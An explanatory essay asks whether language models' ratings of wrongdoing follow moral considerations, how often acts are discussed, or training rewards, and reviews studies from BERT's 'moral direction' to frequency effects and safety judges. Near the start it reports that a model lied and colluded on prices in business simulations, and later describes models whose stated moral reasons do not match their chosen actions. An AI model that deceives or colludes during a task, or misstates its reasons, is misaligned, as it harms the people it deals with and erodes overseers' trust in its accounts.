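# Do a Language Model's Ratings of Wrongdoing Follow Moral Considerations or How Often Acts Are Discussed?

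## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will rate how morally wrong lying, fraud or price fixing is if someone asks, for instance on a scale from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong). A wrongness rating is that number, or the act's place in the order if the model ranks acts instead. People can give wrongness ratings too. A model's rating may depend on moral considerations, which are features of an act that count for or against it, such as harm, deceit or the consent of the people affected. It may also depend on how often people write about the act and the words they use when they do.

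These acts are interesting to compare because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded on prices in business simulations but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the simulations.

### What the three acts involve

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes as its starting point, is that a person lies by telling someone else something she believes to be false, intending him to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, so he has lied even though the comrade is there. A lie also doesn't have to succeed. A child who says she has no homework when she knows she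 does has lied even if nobody believes her. But if a woman's partner asks about her ex-boyfriend and she truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, leaving out that she saw him last night, she has misled her partner without lying to him. The word "lie" covers white lies, such as praising a spouse's ugly dress, as well as perjury and a lie to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding, which most people would think justified.

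Fraud is a deliberate misrepresentation of a material fact (one that matters to another person's decision), when that person relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. USLegal's *Fraud Law and Legal Definition* adds that the deceiver must know the statement is false and intend it to make the other person act. A lie that nobody relies on is not fraud in this sense. A seller can also commit fraud without lying, by purposely keeping quiet about a material fact, since an omission is never a lie on the traditional definition. Fraud can be both a crime and a civil wrong, over which the victim can sue, and its exact elements differ between legal systems, as the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) points out.

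Price fixing is an agreement between competitors on price. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance page *Price fixing* includes agreements to raise, lower or stabilize prices, whether written, spoken or evident only from the companies' conduct. Competitors may charge the same price if they have not agreed to do so. Wheat farmers charge similar prices because their wheat is similar, and a shop may match a rival's discount if it decides to on its own. But competitors who have agreed on a price cannot defend themselves by arguing that it was reasonable, and an individual risks up to ten years in prison.

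| Moral consideration | Lying | Fraud | Price fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceit | Always intended | Always, by false statement or by silence | Usually, by concealment; no false statement necessary |
| Size and spread of loss | Anything from none to ruinous | A loss to whoever relied on the deceit | Often a small overcharge to each of many buyers |
| Identifiable victim | The person addressed, if there is any harm | Usually one person or company | Often a crowd of buyers who never find out |
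| Illegality | Mostly legal, with exceptions such as perjury | A civil wrong and often a crime | Almost always illegal in the US, and often a crime |
| Secrecy | The speaker hides what she believes | The scheme depends on hiding the truth | Competitors often make the agreement in secret |

Someone who cares only about moral considerations could still rank these acts in several different orders. If deceit matters most, price fixing may rank as the mildest, since competitors can do it without lying to anyone. If total loss matters most, a cartel in a staple good could be worse than nearly any single fraud. Illegality fits awkwardly in the table, because a law against an act might itself be a reason not to do it, or might only be a sign that lawmakers thought the act harmful. A word like "lying" also doesn't specify a case, so the rater has to imagine one. A low rating for lying and a high one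 for fraud might mean only that the rater pictured the lie about the ugly dress and a fraud that took a pensioner's savings.

### How a model comes to have a rating

A language model's ratings of wrongdoing normally come from its training, not from a list written by its developers. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word (strictly, each next piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the training corpus. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5.

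A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues text. Given the words "On a scale from 0 to 10, the wrongness of price fixing is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the numbers. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its average rating is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. So a researcher can compute a base model's ratings even if nobody has set out to teach it right from wrong.

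This can happen even if the corpus contains no sentence that rates price fixing at 7. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, searched pretraining data for the sources of models' moral reasoning in several languages and found little direct reproduction of training text. So what models learn about morality seems to be mostly more general than quotations from the corpus. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used a simple linear method to identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, and takes this to suggest that learning from text can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision. It also lists reasons for caution, including gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases.

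The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward some answers over others, to shape how it answers and acts. Anthropic describes the goal as an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave. It pays crowd workers to help, partly by choosing the answers they prefer. Post-training shifts the probabilities, so a model that would have rated an act 7 after pretraining might rate it 9 after post-training, or decline to give a number. Most people only use models that have gone through both stages, and a single rating from such a model is not enough to tell which stage is responsible for it.

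### Three explanations of the ratings

One explanation is that ratings follow moral considerations. A rating would then go up when an act does more harm or involves more deceit, go down when the people affected consent, and stay the same when nothing morally important changes.

Another possibility is that ratings follow wording and discussion frequency, which is how often a specified body of text mentions an act. An act's rating would then depend on how much people write about it and on whether its name usually appears near words like "scandal" and "victim", even if the moral facts were the same.

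Ratings may instead follow what training rewarded and punished. An act would get a high rating if post-training penalized the model for excusing or committing it, and an act that post-training hardly addressed would keep roughly the rating it had before.

An article in the UAB Reporter (2026) about the philosopher Joshua May's work on testing models gives two cases that show how much the moral explanation requires. People usually disapprove of lying to a spouse, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether it is Monday or Tuesday, however, makes no difference to whether deceit is acceptable. If a model's ratings of wrongdoing follow moral considerations, they must be lower when the lie protects the party and stay the same when only the weekday changes. A model that has learned only that the word "lying" tends to appear in negative contexts might not lower its rating for the party,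 and one that is sensitive to irrelevant wording might change its rating with the weekday.

Each explanation can be partly true of the same model. People who write about a fraud often say who lost what, so the text contains information about harm as well as mentions of the act. Crowd workers may prefer one answer to another for moral reasons, in which case the rewards teach the model some of those reasons. Or the rewards may mainly teach it how a respectable answer sounds. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some support to that last possibility. It analyzed 13 models and found that, whatever their size or design, they overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, and that in some of them the stated reasons did not match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism". This is evidence about how models explain themselves,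 and a model could imitate moral explanations while its ratings still followed harm, so the question about ratings remains open.

### Why agreement with people does not choose between them

One way to check a model's ratings is to ask people the same questions. The human norm for an act is the typical rating that a stated group of people gives it, using the same wording given to the model. A match between the model's ratings and the human norms does not by itself show that the model weighs the same considerations as people.

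Much of the research relies on comparisons like this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 tested whether a model's judgments were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, likewise criticize the field for focusing on predicting verdicts at the expense of moral reasoning.

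A common way to express how well two sets of ratings match is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. At 1 the match is perfect, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 one list falls exactly as the other rises. If x stands for the values in one list, y for the values in the other, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, the correlation is

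r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top of the fraction grows when the same acts are above average in both lists, or below average in both. The bottom rescales the result so that it cannot go beyond 1 or −1. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Act | Model's rating | Human norm | Articles mentioning it, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White lie about a gift | 2 | 1 | 4 |
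| Lie on a job application | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Price fixing | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Insurance fraud | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Swindling pensioners | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The model's ratings average 6 and the human norms average 5. Multiplying each act's two differences from those averages and adding up the products gives 16 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 9 = 29. The squared differences add up to 30 in each list, so the correlation is r = 29/30, or about 0.97. This doesn't reflect the fact that the model is on average a full point harsher than people. The same calculation gives 0.93 for the model's ratings and the article counts, and 0.82 for the human norms and the article counts, so the 0.97 is weaker evidence than it seems that the model judges as people do.

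That last figure is the source of the difficulty. People wrote most of the text, and the attitudes they would report in a survey also affect what they write about and how they write about it. A model that had learned only the frequencies and tone of the text could therefore come close to the human norms without any regard to harm or deceit as such. A model that weighed harm and deceit roughly as people do would also come close, as would one whose post-training rewarded the answers that crowd workers liked. All three explanations predict agreement, so finding it does little to favor one over another. Large disagreements would be more informative, as would a partial correlation, which measures what remains of a correlation after removing the linear effect of a third quantity.

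When other models wrote part of the corpus, some of what a new model learns about fraud comes from synthetic text that an earlier model's post-training shaped. Human opinion can then affect the ratings indirectly, through the earlier model, which makes the explanations a little harder to distinguish.

### Ratings and moral beliefs

Whether a model really believes that fraud is wrong is a separate question. Answering it would require an account of belief, and perhaps of what it takes to care about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others can be morally competent, current models are not. That leaves open why a model rates fraud as more wrong than price fixing.

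The empirical question is which changes affect a model's ratings and which do not. Researchers can study it by changing the act, the wording or the training and recording the new ratings, much as an engineer can test whether a thermostat responds to the air or to sunlight on its casing without a theory of whether it feels warm. Snoswell and colleagues similarly set aside the moral status of models when they discuss what models ought to do.

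The two questions come close to each other in the "facsimile problem", the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) introduces this term and separates moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Ratings that changed with the moral facts and held steady through every change of wording would be good evidence against the cruder sorts of imitation, but they would not show that the model understood anything in the fuller sense or cared about wrongdoing.

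## The view that ratings follow moral considerations

The best argument for this view is that pretraining favors whatever predicts text best, so it should favor learning the considerations behind people's moral reactions. People keep describing new combinations of wrongs and saying what they think of them. A model that stored a separate verdict for each act would predict those reactions badly. It would do better if it had learned what people react to, such as who got hurt, whether someone meant it and whether the victim had agreed, because the same few considerations explain reactions to thousands of different acts.

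Whether a language model's ratings of wrongdoing follow moral considerations is an empirical question, and some of the first measurements came from a model that could not hold a conversation.

### A moral direction in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned language by filling in missing words, mainly in English books and Wikipedia. It never went through the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot, so rewards for respectable answers cannot explain what it picked up about right and wrong. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What is Right*, looked for that knowledge in BERT's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the list had only two numbers, each text would be a point on a sheet of paper. BERT's lists are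 far longer, but the geometry works the same way. The researchers wanted to know whether some straight line through this space runs from wrong to right. They computed a candidate, which they call the moral direction, like this:

1. They chose a set of verbs, some positive ("love", "help"), some negative ("steal", "lie") and some neutral.
2. They put each verb into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?", computed an embedding for each question with SBERT (an extension of BERT that handles whole sentences), and averaged the results, so that each verb had one point.
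3. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the points after subtracting their average, this direction is the vector m of length 1 that makes Σ(xᵢ · m)² as large as possible.
4. To score a new phrase with embedding u, they projected it onto that direction: score = u · m = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + …
5. They divided every score by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

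In an invented example with two numbers per text, suppose m is (0.8, 0.6) and "steal money" is (−0.5, −0.2). The raw score for "steal money" is then −0.40 − 0.12 = −0.52. If "kill people" has a raw score of −0.80, "steal money" has a final score of −0.52/0.80 = −0.65.

Step 3 makes no use of moral labels. It finds the biggest difference among the verbs, whatever that is, and only a comparison with people can show that the difference is a moral one. Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students, and then 234 people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, to answer yes or no to 117 questions about whether to do various things. BERT's scores had a correlation of .78 with the students' answers and .79 with the online participants'. Some of the scores:

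| Act | BERT | Students | Online participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT rates "killing time" as harmless, so the score doesn't depend only on the verb, although "killing time" is also a stock phrase that would have appeared often in BERT's training text. The score for "eating meat" is badly wrong.

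I think a test on 966 pairs of similar sentences, one morally better than the other, is more telling. One pair contrasted shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person, both 100 feet away. The moral direction picked the better sentence 84.16% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentences in such a pair share much of their wording, so a general impression of the topic isn't enough to identify the better one.

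The result depends on the choice of verbs, which Schramowski and colleagues based on an earlier study of moral scores in language models. With verbs drawn at random, the first component had at best a moderate correlation with human scores. Even with the chosen verbs, the moral direction accounted for only 25.64% of the variance in the embeddings. BERT evidently contained information about right and wrong that a researcher could find by choosing suitable verbs, but these results don't show that it sorted acts mainly by their morality.

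### The correlation of .95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, tested a much larger model, GPT-3.5, and reported a higher correlation than those. The researchers showed the model 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate 464 others from five psychology papers. These ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of .95 with the average human ratings, and the researchers ran checks to make sure it had not simply memorized the scenarios.

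They also suggested why a language model might be good at this. Moral judgments depend heavily on a few structural features of a scenario, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim, and these may be easy for a model to detect. This is a short statement of the moral-considerations view. The cases where the model and people disagreed also fit the view fairly well, since they involved conflicting considerations. GPT-3.5 rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and it did not rate coaches rooting for the opposing team as wrong, though people did.

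A correlation of .95 is less precise than it seems when a set contains both good and bad acts. Suppose that people's ratings average +2.5 for half the acts in a set and −2.5 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A rater who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would reach a correlation of about .93, even though it would rate a fib the same as a murder. Lying, fraud and price fixing are all bad acts, so what matters for them is the order among the bad acts. Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote".

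The high correlation between model and human ratings has held up better than the idea that models could replace human participants. Harding and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways, which can be true however high the correlation is. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reproduced the close match on 30 of the original scenarios but found much weaker agreement when small wording changes altered the scenarios' meaning.

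The original team has since responded with a larger set of scenarios. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 72 of the old scenarios so that they differed in how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the other party was and whether the agent meant it. They collected ratings from 727 Americans and four models, the newest of them GPT-5. Correlations between the models' and people's ratings were .97 to .98 on the old scenarios and .89 to .95 on the new ones. On a scale from −4 to 4, the models' average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers attribute much of the models' difficulty in Schröder and colleagues' test to scenarios that also confused people, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten.

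This is probably the view's best evidence from simple agreement with people, because the new scenarios varied the things that should affect ratings if the view is right. It doesn't show that nothing else affects the ratings, because Dillion and colleagues did not vary wording or format while keeping the meaning fixed.

### Agreement on verdicts, disagreement on weights

Nie, Zhang and colleagues found an early sign that models weigh the facts differently from people in *MoCa*, which used 62 moral dilemmas from four cognitive science papers. The dilemmas differed in, for example, whether a death was a means to saving others or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent stood to benefit. The researchers classified the human answers to each dilemma as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4's answers fell into the same category 41.9% of the time, the highest rate of the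 models they tested but much lower than a correlation of .95 might suggest. Newer models agreed with people more overall but still weighed the individual factors quite differently.

Two studies from 2026 examine the weights in newer models.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of what that person did. They put together 229 acts, and a language model assigned each one to one of five levels, from −2 for extreme wrongs to +2 for extreme virtues. Poisoning a neighbor's dog to make it suffer is a −2, punching a friend in an argument a −1, returning a lost wallet with the cash inside a +1, and running into a burning building to save a stranger a +2. The median rating from three human annotators matched the model's for 207 of the 229 acts.

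Ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better when all they had was one act by each. Zhang and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser was rated higher. Then the models made the same choice between people described by two acts each. There were 160 such profiles, and 29,134 choices in all. If a model just adds up a person's acts, the profile's rating should follow

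profile rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

where β and α are constants that the researchers fit separately for each model. This explained 73% of the variance on average, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. So good acts do offset bad ones in these models, and in a fairly orderly way.

But the models' rating of a person depends on more than the sum of the ratings of that person's acts. All ten models rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums were almost the same (2119 and 2120). The average lead was 35 Elo points, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 55% of the time. It is less clear that people share this preference. When 25 participants compared profiles with very different totals, they agreed with the models in 91.2% of their choices. When they compared an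 extreme virtue and a minor wrong with two minor virtues, agreement fell to 62.4%, and the margin of error included 50%.

How much this supports the view depends on what the ratings of single acts are based on, which the study wasn't designed to test. Because both rounds used the same descriptions, a rating of "poisoning a dog" based on the words that usually appear near that phrase would carry over into the profiles just as well as one based on the dog's suffering. The premium also has two possible explanations. Running into a fire may reveal more about someone's character than any number of returned wallets, or a vivid description may simply outweigh a dull one.

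Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the circumstances of an act instead. Each of their dilemmas gives the model a reason to break one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". In one, the model must decide whether to kill the leader of a gang of kidnappers, which is the only way to save the hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The consequentialist variation spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent. The emotional one describes the victims' suffering vividly, with details like "terrified screams". The relational one replaces the strangers with someone close, such as "your family". The resulting dataset has 302 basic dilemmas and 585 variations.

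The measure was the change in how likely the model was to break the rule:

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | basic dilemma)

Sauter and Schirmer gave each version to 22 models 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking option A would not affect the result. In the basic dilemmas, 19 of the models mostly followed the rule. Nearly all of them were more willing to break it in the variations, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

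The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted in the same direction as the models', but different variations had the most effect. People shifted most when the victim was someone close (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit consequences (8.3). On average, the models showed the reverse order, with consequences first and relationships last. A model that agreed with people in the basic dilemmas also did not necessarily change its answers in the same cases. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched the human answer in only 35% of the basic dilemmas, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini, yet its pattern of shifts was closer to people's for two of the three variations. With only 20 dilemmas, these comparisons between individual models are rough.

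A defender of the view can accept most of this, because someone who cares more about consequences than about family ties is still responding to moral considerations, even if most people weigh them differently. If the mismatch holds up, though, it does rule out the stronger claim that models weigh those considerations as people do.

A bigger problem is that Sauter and Schirmer did not add morally irrelevant details to see whether those moved the answers too. In principle, any extra text might make a model less certain and push its answers toward 50%, which would look like a shift toward breaking the rule if the model usually keeps it. One of their results is evidence against this explanation. The shift was about the same size for models that almost always kept the rule as for models already nearer to 50%, whereas a drift toward 50% should have been larger for the stricter models. But this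 result can't rule out that phrases like "terrified screams" affect the answers independently of the suffering they report.

The same study describes a direction similar to BERT's moral direction in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the model's internal activity for each basic dilemma from its activity for a variation of that dilemma, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to variations that had changed the answer more. On 32 dilemmas held back for testing, adding this average to the model's activity as it answered made the model more sensitive to the circumstances, and subtracting it made the model less sensitive. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Schramowski and colleagues had mainly shown that a direction correlates with human judgments, whereas Sauter and Schirmer used one to change the model's judgments. They did this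 in a single small model, and the direction may reflect the tone of the variations as well as their moral content.

### What the view predicts for rare acts

Suppose a hearing-aid fitter secretly turns down his customers' devices so that they will buy more expensive ones. People have probably written much less about this than about mechanics who secretly damage cars to sell repairs. If ratings follow moral considerations, a model should rate the two acts about equally wrong, regardless of how often each is discussed, provided that the loss, the deceit and the risk to the customer are similar. The rating for the fitter should also fall sharply if the customers had agreed to the lower setting as part of a trial.

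On this view, a model's ratings follow moral considerations only when it knows the relevant facts. Bid rotation, for example, is a form of collusion in which companies take turns submitting the winning bid. A model that had rarely seen the term might give it a low rating because it didn't know that the buyer ends up overpaying. The view could still be correct in that case. A low rating would count against the view if the question explained the harm and the model still rated the act as trivial because it was unfamiliar.

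Dillion and colleagues' 2026 results give this view some support, since the models were unlikely to have seen the rewritten scenarios in training. But a new sentence can describe a very familiar kind of act. The researchers did not count how often people discuss the acts, so the study does not directly test the prediction about rarely discussed acts.

### Does matching verdicts amount to moral competence?

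Some philosophers think that results like these are weak evidence of whether a model is good at moral reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues found that all but one of the 69 papers in their survey asked models for verdicts. By their assessment, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and required them to pick out the morally relevant details. In the rest, the researchers had already selected the facts that mattered, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. Thirty-three of the papers asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justification was the basis of the verdict.

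Kilov and colleagues compare predicting people's moral judgments to predicting their answers to math questions. A system that predicted the math answers perfectly would not count as good at math, because it would also reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

They also tested how well models find the relevant facts themselves. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay participants answered questions about 12 published scenarios, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the lay participants at identifying what was morally relevant, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with irrelevant details left in and morally loaded language removed. Three models did worse than the lay participants, and none did better. The researchers estimated that assessors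 would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41% of the time, down from about 53% in the first experiment. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay participants.

There are reasons to be cautious about this reversal. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, style may have influenced the assessors, and all six models are now well behind the best ones. The new scenarios were also unfamiliar, cluttered and neutrally worded, so it isn't clear which change caused the reversal. If it was the neutral wording, that would be some evidence against the moral-considerations view in particular.

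The general reply is that ratings can track moral facts without the model being morally competent. Tracking requires only that the ratings change when the moral facts change, and not otherwise. Competence requires much more, including noticing what matters without help, having good reasons and knowing when to ask for more information. A kitchen scale, for example, tracks weight without being competent at physics. The math comparison also slightly supports the defender's view, because a system that could predict people's answers to sums it had never seen, including their mistakes, would have to respond to the numbers in those sums.

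So the objection doesn't refute the view, at least when a question describes the act in some detail. The objection is stronger when the question only names an act, such as price fixing. The model then has to work out for itself that buyers are overcharged, and a model that is poor at noticing what matters may instead rely on whatever it associates with the words "price fixing".

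## The view that ratings follow how often and in what words an act is discussed

The argument that ratings follow wording and frequency of discussion starts, like the argument for moral considerations, from the fact that pretraining favors whatever predicts text. Information about who gets hurt does help predict what people will say about an unfamiliar wrong. But most sentences about price fixing report that regulators opened an investigation, a company paid a fine or a judge approved a settlement. A model can predict these well by learning which words go together, without representing who ends up overpaying. The same associations are enough to produce a rating when someone later asks for a number from 0 to 10.

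Farid and colleagues found little sign that models copy verdicts from the corpus. In OLMo-2-32B, the open model they traced, the phrases that matched the corpus were concentrated in the explanations rather than in the final decisions. But the view doesn't imply such copying, since a model could build up associations from thousands of sentences without reproducing any of them.

### Four ways for text to shape a rating

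A model may know little about an act that people rarely mention, so that its rating drifts toward the middle of the scale. A simple way to write this is

rating = k × (rating with full knowledge) + (1 − k) × (default rating)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of mentions. Suppose the default is 5 and k is 0.5. An act that the model would rate 9 if it knew enough then gets a 7, and one that it would rate 2 gets a 3.5. Poor knowledge makes serious acts look milder and mild acts look more serious.

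In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) observed a similar flattening in judgments of typicality. People think robins are more typical birds than penguins, for example. The researchers measured how probable several early models found the last word of sentences like "A robin is a bird", for 565 items in ten categories. The models favored typical items, but by less than people did. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words matched people's ratings about as well as some of the smaller neural models, so simple word statistics may explain much of the models' agreement with people. But the study doesn't show that rarity caused the flattening.

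The tone of the words that often surround an act's name may also affect its rating. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Developers use reward models in post-training to score answers as a stand-in for human preferences. The researchers had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model put "pathologist" near the very bottom at −9.25, next to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31. Pathologists do nothing wrong, but text about them is often about disease and death, which may explain the score.

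An act may instead look permissible because people mention it constantly. People write about lying as a normal part of life, such as when someone falsely tells a host that dinner was delicious or claims to be busy. A model trained on many such sentences may learn that nobody minds lying very much.

Finally, some answers are more probable whatever the question. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found that models assign higher probability to the end of a word sequence if the sequence is more frequent in their training data. Possible answers also differ in frequency. For example, the multiple-choice option "A" is also one of the most common words in English, unlike "B". Christian and colleagues found that chatbot-style models tended to give common words like "The" and "A" higher probabilities than words that would answer their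 question. A model might choose 7 out of 10 for similar reasons, and its rating would then depend little on the act.

### Why a test has to state its sign beforehand

Frequent discussion could raise or lower an act's wrongness rating, depending on how people discuss it. If people mostly mention an act to condemn it, each mention strengthens its association with condemnation, so acts discussed more often should get higher ratings. They should get lower ratings if people mostly mention them as something ordinary.

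| Mechanism | Effect of more mentions on the rating | Lying | Price fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor knowledge of rare acts | Moves it away from the middle | Far from the middle, if the model thinks of mild lies | Near the middle |
| Tone of the surrounding words | Raises it, if most mentions condemn the act | Depends on the mix of mild and serious lies | High, if accusations set the tone |
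| Ordinariness | Lowers it | Low | Hardly lowered |
| Probable answers | None | Pulled toward common answers | Pulled toward the same answers |

This makes the view too easy to confirm. A researcher can attribute a correlation of 0.4 between ratings and frequency to the tone of the text, and a correlation of −0.4 to familiar acts looking harmless. A correlation of zero would also fit, since the two effects might cancel out, or poor knowledge might shift the ratings of serious and mild acts in opposite directions. So a researcher has to name the mechanism and the sign of its effect before collecting ratings.

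Predictions based on tone also depend on whether the number or the share of condemning mentions matters. Suppose that lying is mentioned 10,000 times in a corpus and condemned in 2,000 of those mentions, while price fixing is mentioned 100 times and condemned in 90. The model should rate lying as worse if the number matters (2,000 against 90), but price fixing as worse if the share matters (90% against 20%).

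Price fixing is also hard to test because people discuss it mostly in legal text. A court ruling against a company condemns what it did, but usually in flat language, and may not mention the overcharged customers. A model would rate price fixing as more wrong if it had learned from the accusation, but might rate it lower if it had learned from the lack of outrage. The result of any test will therefore depend heavily on how the researcher counts and sorts the mentions.

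Ratings of these two acts alone also can't show whether this view is right. If a model rates lying at 3 and price fixing at 7, it may have learned that lying is ordinary, or that nearly everyone who mentions price fixing is accusing somebody of it. Or its rating of lying may be based on a mild case.

### What frequency does to arithmetic and facts

The evidence that frequency matters at all comes mostly from tasks with right answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three early open models on arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection of English text on which the models were trained. They measured

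gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B, the largest of the models, got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. It got 88.2% of additions right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Multiplying by 24 instead of 23 changed its accuracy by more than 20 points. Even the less common numbers appeared millions of times.

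Frequency made very little difference in one task, converting decades to years, where GPT-J was almost perfect when given eight examples. The researchers suggest that GPT-J could learn the rule because the task is so simple (the model only has to add a zero).

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same kind of thing for trivia questions. If the question was where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of a large model called BLOOM-176B went from 25% to above 55%. One might suspect that questions about obscure things are just harder, but on a second set of questions human accuracy was highest for those with the fewest documents. (The people could see background text, so this comparison isn't entirely fair to the models.)

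They also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that had few.

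Counts of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well than counts of documents that mentioned both, and they did not predict it for pairs that seldom appeared together. By analogy, how often a corpus mentions price fixing may matter less for moral ratings than how often it mentions price fixing together with a judgment of it.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, asked when these effects arise. They trained 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public text in a fixed order, and saved copies of each throughout training. They then reran versions of the arithmetic and trivia tests. Accuracy began to correlate with frequency only after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models rarely answered correctly. In multiplication, the accuracy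 gap between common and rare numbers kept widening as training continued. Larger size and longer training did not remove the effect within this range, although 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. Researchers still treat rarity as a problem for facts. *RPDR* (2026) presents a method for answering questions about rarely mentioned things, on the premise that large models struggle to memorize them.

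### Safety judges and rare words

One study comes closer to moral ratings because it examines models' verdicts. Companies often use language models as safety judges, which decide whether a user's request is safe or unsafe. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge, and 194 English prompts that referred to slang or events from after July 2024.

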